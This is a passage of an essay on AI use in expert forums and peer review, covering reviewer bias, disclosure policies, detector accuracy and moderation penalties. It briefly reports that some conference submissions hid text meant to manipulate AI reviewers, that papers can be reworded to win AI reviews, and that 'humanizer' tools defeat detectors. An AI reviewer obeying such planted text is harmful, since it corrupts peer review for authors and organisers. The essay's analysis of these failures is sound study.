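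*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that AI reviews at ICLR 2026 resembled one another more than human reviews did, in every research area it examined. It also tested how well review scores predicted the conference's decisions. When an accepted paper was compared with a rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. Human and AI scores together predicted decisions better than either alone. Predicting decisions is again a weak test, because the area chairs had read the reviews before they decided. If they trusted human reviews more, or ignored reviews that looked AI-written, human scores would predict decisions better even without being more accurate.

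### Do AI reviewers favour AI-written papers and famous authors?

*LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers gave higher scores to AI-written papers than to comparable human ones. People with graduate training in computer science then compared the 15 pairs of papers with the largest gap, without knowing which paper was which. Two people judged each pair, and they chose the human-written paper in 17 of the 30 judgments (56.7%) and the AI-written one in 10 (33.3%). These results give reason to look for a bias, but they don't show how large it is, because the sample was small and contained only the pairs where the AI reviewers were most likely to have gone wrong.

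Real conferences show a different pattern. In Pangram's analysis of ICLR 2026, papers with more AI-written text got lower scores, though those scores combined human and AI reviews. Sharma, Joachims and Dean found no special preference for AI-written papers in AI-assisted reviews. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient toward weak papers in general, and AI-written papers were more common among weak submissions, so the reviews can appear to favour AI-written papers.

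*Style over Substance?* (2026) found that rewriting papers without changing the research could change the outcome of AI reviews. Authors could exploit this by revising a paper until a popular model gave it a favourable review. More crudely, two submissions to Agents4Science contained text meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organisers rejected both.

*Need or Reputation?* (2026) describes several simulations in which AI reviewers favoured authors who were prominent or came from elite institutions. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of AI reviewers, notes that among human reviewers, institutional prestige is the best-documented advantage of this kind. Large machine-learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers for this reason, and the same precaution should work for a model that sees only the anonymous paper. A model with web search, though, might find an earlier version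 online that names the authors. AAAI told its system to ignore papers that had not been peer reviewed when searching for related work, which would have made this less likely.

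## Should AI involvement be disclosed?

Readers on a forum or mailing list know, or think they know, who wrote a post, and they use the name to decide how much to believe and what to ask next. Conference reviewers, by contrast, usually judge a paper without knowing who wrote it. The case for disclosing AI involvement rests mainly on forum readers' use of names. The case against it rests partly on doubts about whether readers need to know, and on experiments in which people who admitted using AI were trusted less.

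### A post as testimony

Suppose the engineer from the IETF working group writes, "I ran this protocol under heavy load and it collapsed." Philosophers call a statement like this testimony. If she attached her test log, it would be evidence no matter who sent it. Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) argues that her word gives readers a different kind of reason to believe the claim, because in telling them she openly takes responsibility for its truth. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this the "assurance view", because a speaker who tells people something also assures them that it is true. If a colleague repeats her claim and somebody challenges it, he can refer the challenger to her, and she ought to have an answer.

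TsviBT (2025) made a similar argument in the LessWrong post *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. Two people can publish identical texts after very different thinking, and readers have good reason to treat the texts differently. Someone who posts a claim normally implies that they have good grounds for it, think it worth the reader's time and will answer questions about it. Readers remember who has been right before and rely on that when they are short of time. A person who pastes in a model's output, whom TsviBT accuses of "making me interact with nothing," gets the benefit of this trust without having a view to defend.

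TsviBT advises against posting a model's text if it contains something surprising that the poster hasn't investigated, because the poster doesn't know whether it is correct. TsviBT adds that a poster who has investigated it can write something better without the model, and that there is little reason to post text that contains nothing surprising.

The advice for people who have investigated is the weakest part. Feng settles on a position before writing to the IETF, but may still not write English as well as the assistant. TsviBT would prefer the rough version because a person struggling to say something true leaves clues to what they meant, but a busy chair may not have time to follow them.

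The essay also claims that there is no mind behind AI-written text that is investigating anything or will come back with second thoughts. Commenters disputed this at the time, and it is harder to defend for the agents of late 2026, which can run a test and return to a thread weeks later. But the case for disclosure doesn't depend on this claim, because, as one reply to the essay pointed out, AI-written text isn't the poster's testimony, whether or not it is the AI's.

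### Can people vouch for words they did not write?

Some readers would rather judge a claim by its content. One commenter on TsviBT's essay tested this idea with two imaginary posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The other collects first-person accounts of human rights abuses from Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. If an AI system wrote both, the number keeps its value because anyone can check it, but the accounts are worthless.

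Expert discussion contains claims that readers can check and claims they must take on trust, often in the same message. Anyone can confirm from the draft standard that the engineer's protocol has no way to slow down. Readers have only her word that she watched it collapse, so they have a greater need to know whether she wrote that sentence.

A philosophical example favours judging contributions by their content. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a teacher who rejects evolution but teaches it accurately from textbooks. Her pupils seem to learn that evolution is true even though she doesn't believe it. Perhaps readers can likewise learn from a reliable model, even if it has no beliefs. However, the pupils' textbooks come from people who know the subject, while a forum reader may not know where a model's claim came from.

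A person can also adopt words that someone else drafted, as politicians do with speeches. Another commenter on the essay compared AI-written text to a ghostwriter's expansion of a rough draft. Moran's account seems to allow this, since it depends on the speaker taking responsibility for the claim, and someone can do that after reading a draft closely. TsviBT accepts part of this point, agreeing that the objection weakens as a person changes more of the model's text.

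People may vouch for a draft too easily. A participant in *Narrowed Any*, a discussion about the Swift programming language, observed that most people feel they are lying when they write something convincing that they can't back up. They can much more easily leave such a sentence unquestioned when a model has written it.

Buck, a LessWrong author, produced a post with Claude Opus 4.1 and then heavily edited it. A reader worried about whether its personal statements were honest, including one about Buck's unsupervised time online as a teenager. Buck published his original draft, which contained word for word the two statements the reader had picked out, and the reader accepted that they were honest.

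### LessWrong's marked blocks

LessWrong's moderators drew on TsviBT's essay when they rewrote their rules in March 2026, a change they explained in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. The site's first policy set a guideline of a minute's work per 50 words and told people to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. In practice this was close to a ban, and the moderators admitted that they had enforced it mostly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones.

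Under the new rules, authors may include AI-written text in a post if they put it in a block that names the model. This applies to text a model wrote, even if a person later edited it, and to human text that a model substantially revised. Authors don't need a block for text that a model only lightly edited, or for facts and arguments that they found with a model's help but put in their own words. Posts that score too high on an AI-text detector are rejected automatically, including those by established users.

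These rules depend more on who wrote a post's words than on who did the thinking behind them. Feng's routine would require a block because the assistant writes the draft. Someone who asked a model what to think and then put the answer in their own words would not need one, although Feng objects to delegating thinking in this way. One commenter said that knowing whether a model had supplied the facts and arguments mattered far more than knowing whether it had written the words.

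Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, objected that the rules treated very different uses of AI alike. He often dictates a full rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his past writing, and edits the result until he is happy with it. He thought the policy would have required the label on several of his popular posts, and that readers would take the label as a sign of low-quality text they should ignore. He said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere. He proposed that authors choose from a range of tags showing how much a model had contributed.

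A moderator replied that such a tag would miss the point, because LessWrong posts often contain remarks like "I was surprised by X", and readers can't tell from a "half AI-written" tag whether the author was surprised. Nanda then suggested a statement that he stood by the piece as much as if he had written it himself. The moderator said this was roughly the right standard but didn't trust people to apply it, since new users made the same claim every day about poor AI-written posts, and well-regarded users also misjudged their own work, though less often.

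Another author's experience supports the moderator. He had been using Claude to clean up his dictated drafts and had noticed no loss of quality. When he later reread them, he found them basically useless and started rewriting everything by hand. He mostly blamed his own dictation, which had left out too much.

The moderators accepted Nanda's method, counting transcription as a separate use and saying that his posts looked fine and would not have triggered the detector. Authors who had used more AI but stood behind every word could ask for permission to leave out the blocks. This settled Nanda's case, but it also meant that the moderators decided who needed a label by their own judgment rather than by the written definition.

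Several readers also couldn't see where the AI-written part ended, because the blocks differed from the surrounding text mainly in their font. One reader had thought that only the paragraph with the model's name came from the AI. A moderator had made the design unobtrusive so that authors would feel free to include AI-written material.

### The EA Forum's automatic labels

The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. At first, the forum asked authors to disclose AI-written text themselves, at the top of the post. One user objected that an essay's first line should draw the reader in. A moderator answered that disclosure was for the reader, who might otherwise get halfway through the post before learning that a model had written it.

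The moderators found these statements unreliable. Some people added a disclosure when they had used AI only for research, or not at all. Others opened a low-effort AI-written post by claiming that they had substantially edited it and endorsed it. The needless disclosures support the concern, raised in the IETF debate, that notices would become as common as cookie banners. The false endorsements are harder to deal with because they use the same words a careful author would use.

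On 3 July 2026 the Forum replaced authors' statements with automatic labels based on Pangram, the detector used on ICLR's reviews. A post now gets no label or is marked "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI-written text would go unlabelled. Authors can see the label while a post is a draft and can dispute it with the moderators.

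With automatic labels, honest authors are not the only ones whose AI use is disclosed, and nobody has to judge their own work. How well this works depends on the detector, but even a perfect one would give Feng's carefully checked email the same label as an unread chatbot answer. Authors could at least use the old statements to say that someone had checked the text, though some of those statements were false.

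LessWrong's blocks show readers which passages a model wrote and which model wrote them. The EA Forum's labels are less precise but harder for authors to avoid. Neither system requires authors to say who checked the facts.

### How readers respond

The most discouraging evidence for supporters of disclosure is that it can reduce trust. In the 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that the experiments had more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed it, did not prevent the loss. Trust fell whether disclosure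 was voluntary or compulsory, and it fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use.

Most of these situations involved a person whose job was to do the work. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a feeling that using AI was not a legitimate way to do it. Members of an expert forum may feel the same about a colleague's use of AI in an argument, but they can also examine the argument itself.

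Labels seem to matter less when readers are judging an argument from someone they don't know. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. On average, the messages moved support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with an uncertainty of about two points either way. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was.

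Participants had noticed the label, since 94.6% of those who saw it believed that an AI had written the message. But the label described the AI as an expert, and the researchers had corrected factual errors and chosen topics on which few people held strong views. A plainer label might have mattered more. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites work in which labelling corrections of health misinformation as AI-written made them less persuasive, although strong arguments reduced this effect. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels made people less likely to believe what an image implied. That makes sense, because an AI-generated image isn't evidence that something happened, as a photograph normally is.

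*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) studied readers closer to those of an expert community. The 69 participants knew machine learning, and most had or were working towards a doctorate. They rated summaries of machine-learning papers in three versions: the authors' own, the same text edited by a small language model, and one the model had written from the full paper. About half the readers knew which version they had. The others had to guess, and they were right 35 times out of 98, no better than chance. The table gives readers' average trust on a scale from −2 to 2.

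| Version of the summary | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by people, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Readers who knew the source trusted the human-written and AI-edited summaries more, but their trust in the AI-written ones was almost the same. Readers who had to guess suspected AI involvement in every version, including the summaries the authors wrote themselves, so disclosure may have helped by removing that suspicion. The sample is small, and the researchers supplied the information, so no author had to disclose using AI. The results still give some reason to think that experts would accept AI editing if everyone routinely disclosed it. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, also found that not every disclosure lowers trust.

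Schilke and Reimann asked about trust in a person, while Gallegos and colleagues measured whether an argument changed people's minds. In an expert community, disclosing AI involvement could leave an argument as convincing as before but still damage its author's reputation.

AI systems now read disclosures too. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six AI reviewers rate versions of 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 that differed only in their statement about AI use. Statements about help with writing, code or research made no significant difference. All six reviewers gave lower ratings on average when the statement said that AI had done everything, and three gave significantly lower ratings when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments under the authors' review. In a simulation where one of those three made the decisions, authors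 who disclosed the agent lost between 8 and 18 more of every 100 acceptances than they would have from a second review alone. Leysen and colleagues knew of no study that had isolated the effect of such a statement on human reviewers.

### The incentive to hide AI use

Authors who expect disclosure to reduce readers' trust have a reason to hide their AI use. Being exposed damages trust more than disclosing does, but not everyone who hides it is exposed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an author always loses 20 points of trust by disclosing and loses 30 if exposed. Authors who hide their AI use then lose less trust on average if readers catch fewer than two in three of them.

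Researchers seem to rarely disclose AI use in journal articles. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge*, searched the full text of about 164,000 papers for disclosures of AI use. According to a summary in *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), around 70% of the journals they analysed had AI policies, but only about 0.1% of the examined papers from 2023 onward disclosed any use. Leysen and colleagues cite another estimate from the same research, that papers whose wording suggested AI use outnumbered papers disclosing it by roughly 40 to one in early 2025.

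*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that no mandate will produce truthful disclosure while readers punish authors for disclosing, because authors will comply as little as they can. The paper also points out that a ban makes disclosure impossible. A reviewer who has used AI at a journal that forbids it can't say so without admitting a violation. The same is true on Stack Overflow, which bans AI-written text. A community with such a ban gives up the chance to learn from its members how they use AI.

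Compulsory disclosure statements can be boilerplate. For *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) extracted AI-use statements from 12,577 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, about 64% of those they examined. One statement, which the AI-text detector Pangram flagged as AI-generated, appeared word for word in 95 unrelated papers. It said that a language model had only polished the writing and that the authors took full responsibility.

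Authors may hide AI use to avoid bias rather than to deceive. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that authors who disclose using AI for translation may reveal that English is not their first language, which reviewers may hold against them. They suggest hiding such disclosures from reviewers until a decision has been made. They add that disclosure can help authors, who can point to it if a detector later overstates how much they used AI.

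### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies the disclosure rules in Article 50 from 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems must ensure that people who interact directly with them know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to allow more time to comply for systems already on the market.

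Under another rule, "deployers", the people and organisations that use an AI system, must disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Most forum posts probably fall outside this rule. The Act doesn't treat people as deployers when they use AI for a personal, non-professional activity, so it exempts a hobbyist answering questions on Stack Overflow. An engineer who posts for her employer about congestion in a draft protocol might count as a deployer, but the topic may not be a matter of public interest. If she has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it, she probably doesn't have to disclose anything. The rule would apply more clearly to a company whose agent publishes unreviewed articles about vaccine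 safety.

The legal duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI might cover an agent that argues on a mailing list. But the duty falls on the agent's provider, and it isn't always obvious who that is. TomWikiAssist, for example, combined one company's model with free software and its operator's instructions. Expert communities therefore can't leave disclosure to the law.

### What a useful disclosure contains

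A useful disclosure identifies which part of the work an AI did. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer science researchers how necessary disclosure was for 21 tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing new hypotheses 3.54, while editing for readability scored below 2.5. Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work with loose supervision. Yet 96.5% of the ICLR disclosure statements mentioned editing and only 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. Editing is probably much more common, but readers learn mostly about the use that concerns them least. A community could make disclosure optional for spelling and grammar corrections, and require it when an AI supplied the evidence or the argument.

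The disclosure should also name the system. Fewer than half of the researchers wanted this, but it takes only a few words, and readers who know a model's usual mistakes can look for them. If people later discover that a particular version makes up measurements, they will know which posts to recheck.

Readers also need to know who checked the work and how. In the survey, 62% of researchers expected a disclosure to describe human oversight. "The authors reviewed the output" is too vague, because it could describe a ten-second skim. Mohapatra and Pruthi's template has authors give specifics, for example that two of them tested the generated code.

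Finally, someone has to take responsibility for the result. Although 71% of the researchers expected authors to do so, authors did in only 23% of the ICLR statements. At EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference where many authors disclosed through a checklist, the figure was 2%.

The engineer could cover all of this in a few lines: "I found this problem myself and wrote it up in Portuguese. Claude translated it. I checked the figures against my test log, and I stand behind every claim." She could also add the Portuguese original below her signature, much as Buck published his draft. A colleague who reads Portuguese could then point out a mistranslation, such as "will fail" becoming "may face some challenges".

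An autonomous agent should identify its operator, at least by an account that others can contact, and say plainly if no person has checked the post. Readers could then decide whether to spend time checking it themselves.

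## Can undisclosed AI text be detected reliably?

The best commercial detectors rarely mistake a person's unaided English for AI output, and they catch nearly all text copied straight from a familiar chatbot. They do much worse when the model has imitated a particular author, when software has disguised the text, or when the text comes from certain models. Even a correct result shows only that an AI system worded the text, not who came up with the ideas, which moderators often want to know.

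### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is, because language models tend to produce likely words. The detector runs the text through its own language model and calculates the text's "perplexity", which is low when the words are easy for that model to predict. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the commercial detector GPTZero uses perplexity along with "burstiness", which is how much the predictability varies across the text.

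Pangram, which the EA Forum uses for its labels, is a neural network trained to tell human from AI writing, and it doesn't rely on perplexity. It was repeatedly given extra training on the human texts it was most likely to mistake for AI writing. NeurIPS (2026), which ran Pangram on conference submissions, explained that the detector divides a long document into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-written text, and flags those above 0.75. The score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a paper can score 100% even if a person wrote some of its sentences.

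### Tests on human and AI writing

In June 2026, Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on 495 passages that well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists had written before 2022. It also had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write passages, some from a prompt of a few words and others by imitating five samples of an author's work.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Simple AI passages missed | Imitations missed |
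|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

Scientific writing was the hardest to judge. Pangram missed a quarter of the scientific imitations, including 16 of the 33 by Gemini. This matters for expert communities, where much of the writing is technical and members have years of posts for a model to imitate. Members who use a model this way may not be trying to fool anyone. Neel Nanda, for example, gives Gemini samples of his past writing because he wants the result to sound like him.

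Detectors vary widely in quality. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy, while open-source tools wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text. Good detectors also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero classed as human 108 of 500 news articles that an earlier version of Pangram had called AI-written.

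New models can make a detector's test results out of date. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT. The detector Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. But in a sample of 400 rewrites per model, it missed 6.5% of GPT-5's and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. The newest models were not always the hardest to detect.

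Nakajima and Mizuno also trained detectors to see why this happens. A detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, although the same method had caught more than 99% of the previous model's. Detectors failed most when a new model's vocabulary differed most from its predecessors'. Running 23 detectors, one for each model, caught nearly every rewrite but wrongly flagged about one human abstract in eight. A community that adopts a detector therefore has to recheck it whenever a major model comes out. On 30 September 2026, Pangram retired the version used in this study and in Epoch AI's test.

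### Edited text and second-language writers

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of published abstracts. Pangram flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged 64% of the polished versions, and GPTZero flagged 38%. The researchers then ran all the AI versions, including abstracts that Gemini had written from scratch, through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI-written text, and the two detectors caught fewer than 4% of them. Someone who openly uses a model to polish their own argument may be more likely to be flagged than someone who generates the whole text and disguises it.

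The polishing in that study went well beyond fixing grammar. In a test on only ten passages, NeurIPS found that Pangram flagged nothing when a model only proofread or lightly copy-edited a human passage, or wrote no more than a fifth of it. The two results are compatible if detectors respond to how much of the wording a model has changed.

Early detectors often mistook second-language writing for AI text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers, but almost none by American eighth-graders. The misjudged essays used more predictable words. When ChatGPT replaced these with words a native speaker might choose, the detectors flagged fewer essays. Non-native writing isn't more predictable in every language, however. In *Different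 Time, Different Language* (2026), essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers.

Pangram's low error rates on famous authors and published abstracts don't show whether it is fair to an engineer writing hurried emails in her second language. If she writes in Portuguese and has a model translate the message, Pangram's result is even less informative. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that the model card for Pangram 4.1 puts AI translations outside the detector's scope.

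### How many flagged posts did people write?

Suppose 500 of a forum's 10,000 posts are AI-written. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,500 human posts would flag 475 AI posts and 95 human posts, so people would have written one in six of the flagged posts.

A detector with a 1% false positive rate has a 1% chance of flagging any given human post. A moderator looking at a flagged post needs to know the chance that a person wrote it, which also depends on how common AI-written posts are.

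| AI-written posts in 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged posts written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 51%, about one in two |
| 500 | 475 | 95 | 17%, one in six |
| 2,000 | 1,900 | 80 | 4%, about one in 25 |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 1%, about one in 96 |

A flag is also more reliable if moderators scan only posts that already look suspicious, because a larger share of those will be AI-written. A better detector would help too. If Pangram's error rate on human abstracts held for forum posts, it would wrongly flag about two of the 9,500 human posts. But if everyone posting AI-written text used a model like Muse-Glimmer, Pangram would miss about 400 of the 500 AI-written posts.

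Even a detector that never flagged human writing wouldn't show moderators whether the ideas in a flagged text were the author's own. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, illustrated this with a simple model of a conference where 40% of authors do their own thinking and much of their own writing, 40% leave most of both to AI, and 20% have their own ideas but get AI to write them up. The detector flags the last two groups alike, so a third of the flagged papers contain the author's own ideas. If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting through an unacceptable one, rejecting everything flagged does as much harm as good. If the share of authors who, like Feng, have AI write up their own ideas rises to 25% and the first group shrinks to 35%, the policy does more harm than good. Hullman made up these percentages, and nobody knows the real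 ones.

### What counts as proof

In private instructions that led to the 2023 moderators' strike, Stack Exchange (2023) told moderators that they could suspend a user for posting AI-written text only if the user freely admitted it. An obvious chatbot phrase left in a post, such as a mention of the model's knowledge cutoff, counted as an admission. Moderators could not rely on detector results or their own sense of the style.

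The company had tested detectors on posts written before ChatGPT's release and found that they wrongly flagged 32%. Requiring several detectors to agree still left an error rate of about 12%. The company also reported that users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as expected from their participation, while users in the United States received 0.6 times the expected number. It took this as evidence of bias, but one commenter pointed out that ChatGPT might be more popular in some countries.

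kaya3, a member of the community, replied to the company's data that a detector's error rate is not the moderators' error rate. Moderators combined several kinds of evidence, so their mistakes should have been rarer. The company had no direct measure of how often they were wrong. Its standard protected the innocent, but it also protected anyone careful enough to delete the chatbot's phrases and not confess.

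In August 2023 Stack Exchange withdrew the instructions and apologised to moderators who had felt accused of racism. Under the interim policy, moderators needed one strong sign of AI use or several weak ones. Moderators asked the company to keep the list of signs secret so that people couldn't write in ways that avoided them. Secrecy also makes it harder for a suspended user to contest the evidence, though company staff could ask a moderator which signs had led to a decision.

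Wikipedia's rule that style alone can't justify sanctions is easier to apply because its editors can remove any sentence the cited source doesn't support, whoever wrote it. Repeated misuse of AI can count as disruptive editing and lead to a suspension, which the editor can appeal, according to SiliconANGLE's *Wikipedia cracks down on contributors using AI to generate content* (2026).

LessWrong automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on an AI detector, and the moderators lowered that threshold in March 2026 after months of reviewing submissions. A wrongly rejected author loses time and may have to ask the moderators for help, but this is much less serious than a suspension.

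NeurIPS imposed a harsher penalty in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. Its rules required people to write the papers, with AI used only for copy-editing and similar changes. To avoid blaming authors for a few AI-written sentences in a long passage, the organisers reran Pangram with windows of about 100 words. They rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of submissions, without the usual right of appeal:

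- 77 papers because Pangram flagged at least 90% of the text.
- 79 papers because it flagged at least 80% and there was another warning sign, such as an author with several solo papers.
- 22 papers because it flagged at least half and the authors had denied using AI or not declared it.

The organisers gave authors a chance to prove that another 123 papers complied, using earlier drafts and an analysis of what the AI had changed. They argued that authors who use AI heavily should bear the burden of proof, because otherwise reviewers have to work out whether anyone checked the text.

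A very high score across a whole paper is good evidence that AI did much of the writing, which the rule prohibited. But the organisers' own tests of permitted editing were small, and the 77 authors rejected on the score alone might have had drafts to show too. Checking them would have taken the organisers some time, and an author who is wrongly rejected loses months of work.

### How ICML punished its reviewers

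ICML's 2026 organisers enforced their ban on language models by placing hidden marks in the submitted papers, not by using a general AI-text detector. These marks could leave recognisable traces in reviews generated from those files. A person then checked every flagged review. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at one in 10,000.

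The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. They deleted the reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged. The 506 reviewers included 398 "reciprocal reviewers", whose reviewing was tied to their own submissions. The organisers rejected 497 papers linked to this group, about 2% of all submissions.

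The penalty also affected innocent co-authors. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that a reviewer's violation could lead to the rejection of all their submissions, "regardless of the merit". A doctoral student could therefore lose a sound paper because a senior colleague pasted someone else's paper into a chatbot. The organisers also regretted the disruption to other people's papers, since area chairs might need to find new reviewers, and reviewers whose own papers had been rejected might stop responding.

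The method mostly caught careless people. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that it might find only the most egregious cases, and more than a fifth of the uncaught reviewers who answered ICML's later survey admitted breaking the ban. Still, the people it caught had little reason to complain of being surprised, since nobody who strongly preferred the looser rule had to review under the ban. Some of them wrote to the organisers to accept responsibility.

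### What a detector's result can justify

A detector's result is good enough for a label that the author can dispute. The EA Forum's broad bands suit this because a small error in the score usually won't change the label, and a wrong label is easy to remove. The label should describe only the wording.

It is also a good reason for a moderator to look more closely. Karr and colleagues recommend considering drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation. On a technical list, the moderator could also ask a follow-up question. An engineer who ran a test herself and had a model write it up should be able to answer.

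Automatic suspensions need much stronger evidence than a detector can provide. Before a community punishes someone for breaking a rule about AI, it should show them the evidence, let them respond, and then have a human decide.

Detectors can't distinguish text posted by an autonomous agent from chatbot text pasted in by a person, so moderators have to look at behaviour, such as MJ Rathbun's round-the-clock activity.

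## How much should an AI contribute?

An AI agent can contribute too much even if it openly identifies itself and everything it posts is correct. Writing now takes almost no effort, but people read no faster than before, and an expert may still need hours to check a claim.

### What forty posts cost

If an agent posts a 600-word message to a specialist forum and 200 people read it at 240 words a minute, each spends two and a half minutes on it, or 500 minutes in total. The agent can write forty such posts in minutes, but reading them would take those 200 people a combined 333 hours or so, more than eight 40-hour working weeks.

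Many readers would skim, but even if everyone stopped after 100 words, the forty posts would take up about 56 hours of readers' time in total. Checking the posts takes additional time, and fewer people can do it. If each post contains one claim that an expert needs an hour to verify, checking adds another 40 hours.

A person's 600-word post also takes its readers 500 minutes in total, and a good one is worth that time. But someone who needs two hours to write a post has a reason to ask first whether anyone wants it, and would need 80 hours to write forty posts. An agent's operator has much less reason to ask, because other people spend nearly all the time. W3C's Advisory Board had this in mind when it warned of "second-hand burdening". The simplest remedy is for agents to write less. An agent that makes its point in 100 words instead of 600 saves its 200 readers a total of almost seven hours.

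Long messages can also drive people out of an argument. When the conversation went off course in *Narrowed Any*, the discussion about the Swift programming language, a moderator stepped in and explained how a model can come to dominate a thread. At first, the other participants spend all their time keeping up with its text and have none left to respond. Later they stop trying because they no longer see any value in taking part. In a group that decides by consensus, a chair could then mistake their silence for agreement.

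The moderator asked people who post with a model to check every claim and cut repetition, not to stop using models. The moderator thought that using a model properly would probably never save them time, but would let them write posts they couldn't have written before. This is one person's view of one thread, but 79 forum members endorsed the message.

### Why accurate reports overwhelmed curl

Stack Overflow's moderators struggled with a flood of answers that were often wrong. The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, have had to deal with a large number of false security reports and then an even larger number of accurate ones.

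Anyone who thinks they have found a security flaw in curl can report it. In September 2025, the project received three or four reports a week (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). Seven experienced maintainers, including lead developer Daniel Stenberg, assessed them. Each report took anywhere from hours to several days and usually involved several of the seven.

Many reports from that period described flaws that did not exist. Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe one that attributed the flaw to a function that was not in curl and included a made-up crash and debugging session. At the time, curl ran a bug bounty that paid people who found real flaws, so anyone with a chatbot had a reason to submit reports in the hope that one was correct.

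LWN, a news site about free software, reports that Stenberg tried several milder remedies first. He added a form that asked people to declare AI use, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public helped somewhat. On 1 February 2026, curl ended the bounty.

When curl returned to its old reporting system in March, the false reports had almost disappeared. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before people started using AI. Ending the payments may have discouraged some of the worst reporters, but the tools were improving at the same time, so we can't tell from curl's experience how much difference the money made.

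By May the project was getting more than one report a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quoted in *The pressure*. Stenberg also said in the post that his wife had for the first time raised concerns about his working hours. In October the project got about ten reports a day for several days, Stenberg (2026) reported in *Daniel's week* of 24 October.

Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, wrote that he can't follow the frequent advice to ignore what people call AI slop, because the reports are now typically correct and ignoring a real flaw would leave curl's users exposed. All of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI in some way. They were hundreds of lines long and often repetitive. He preferred reports in which a person first explained the problem in a short paragraph.

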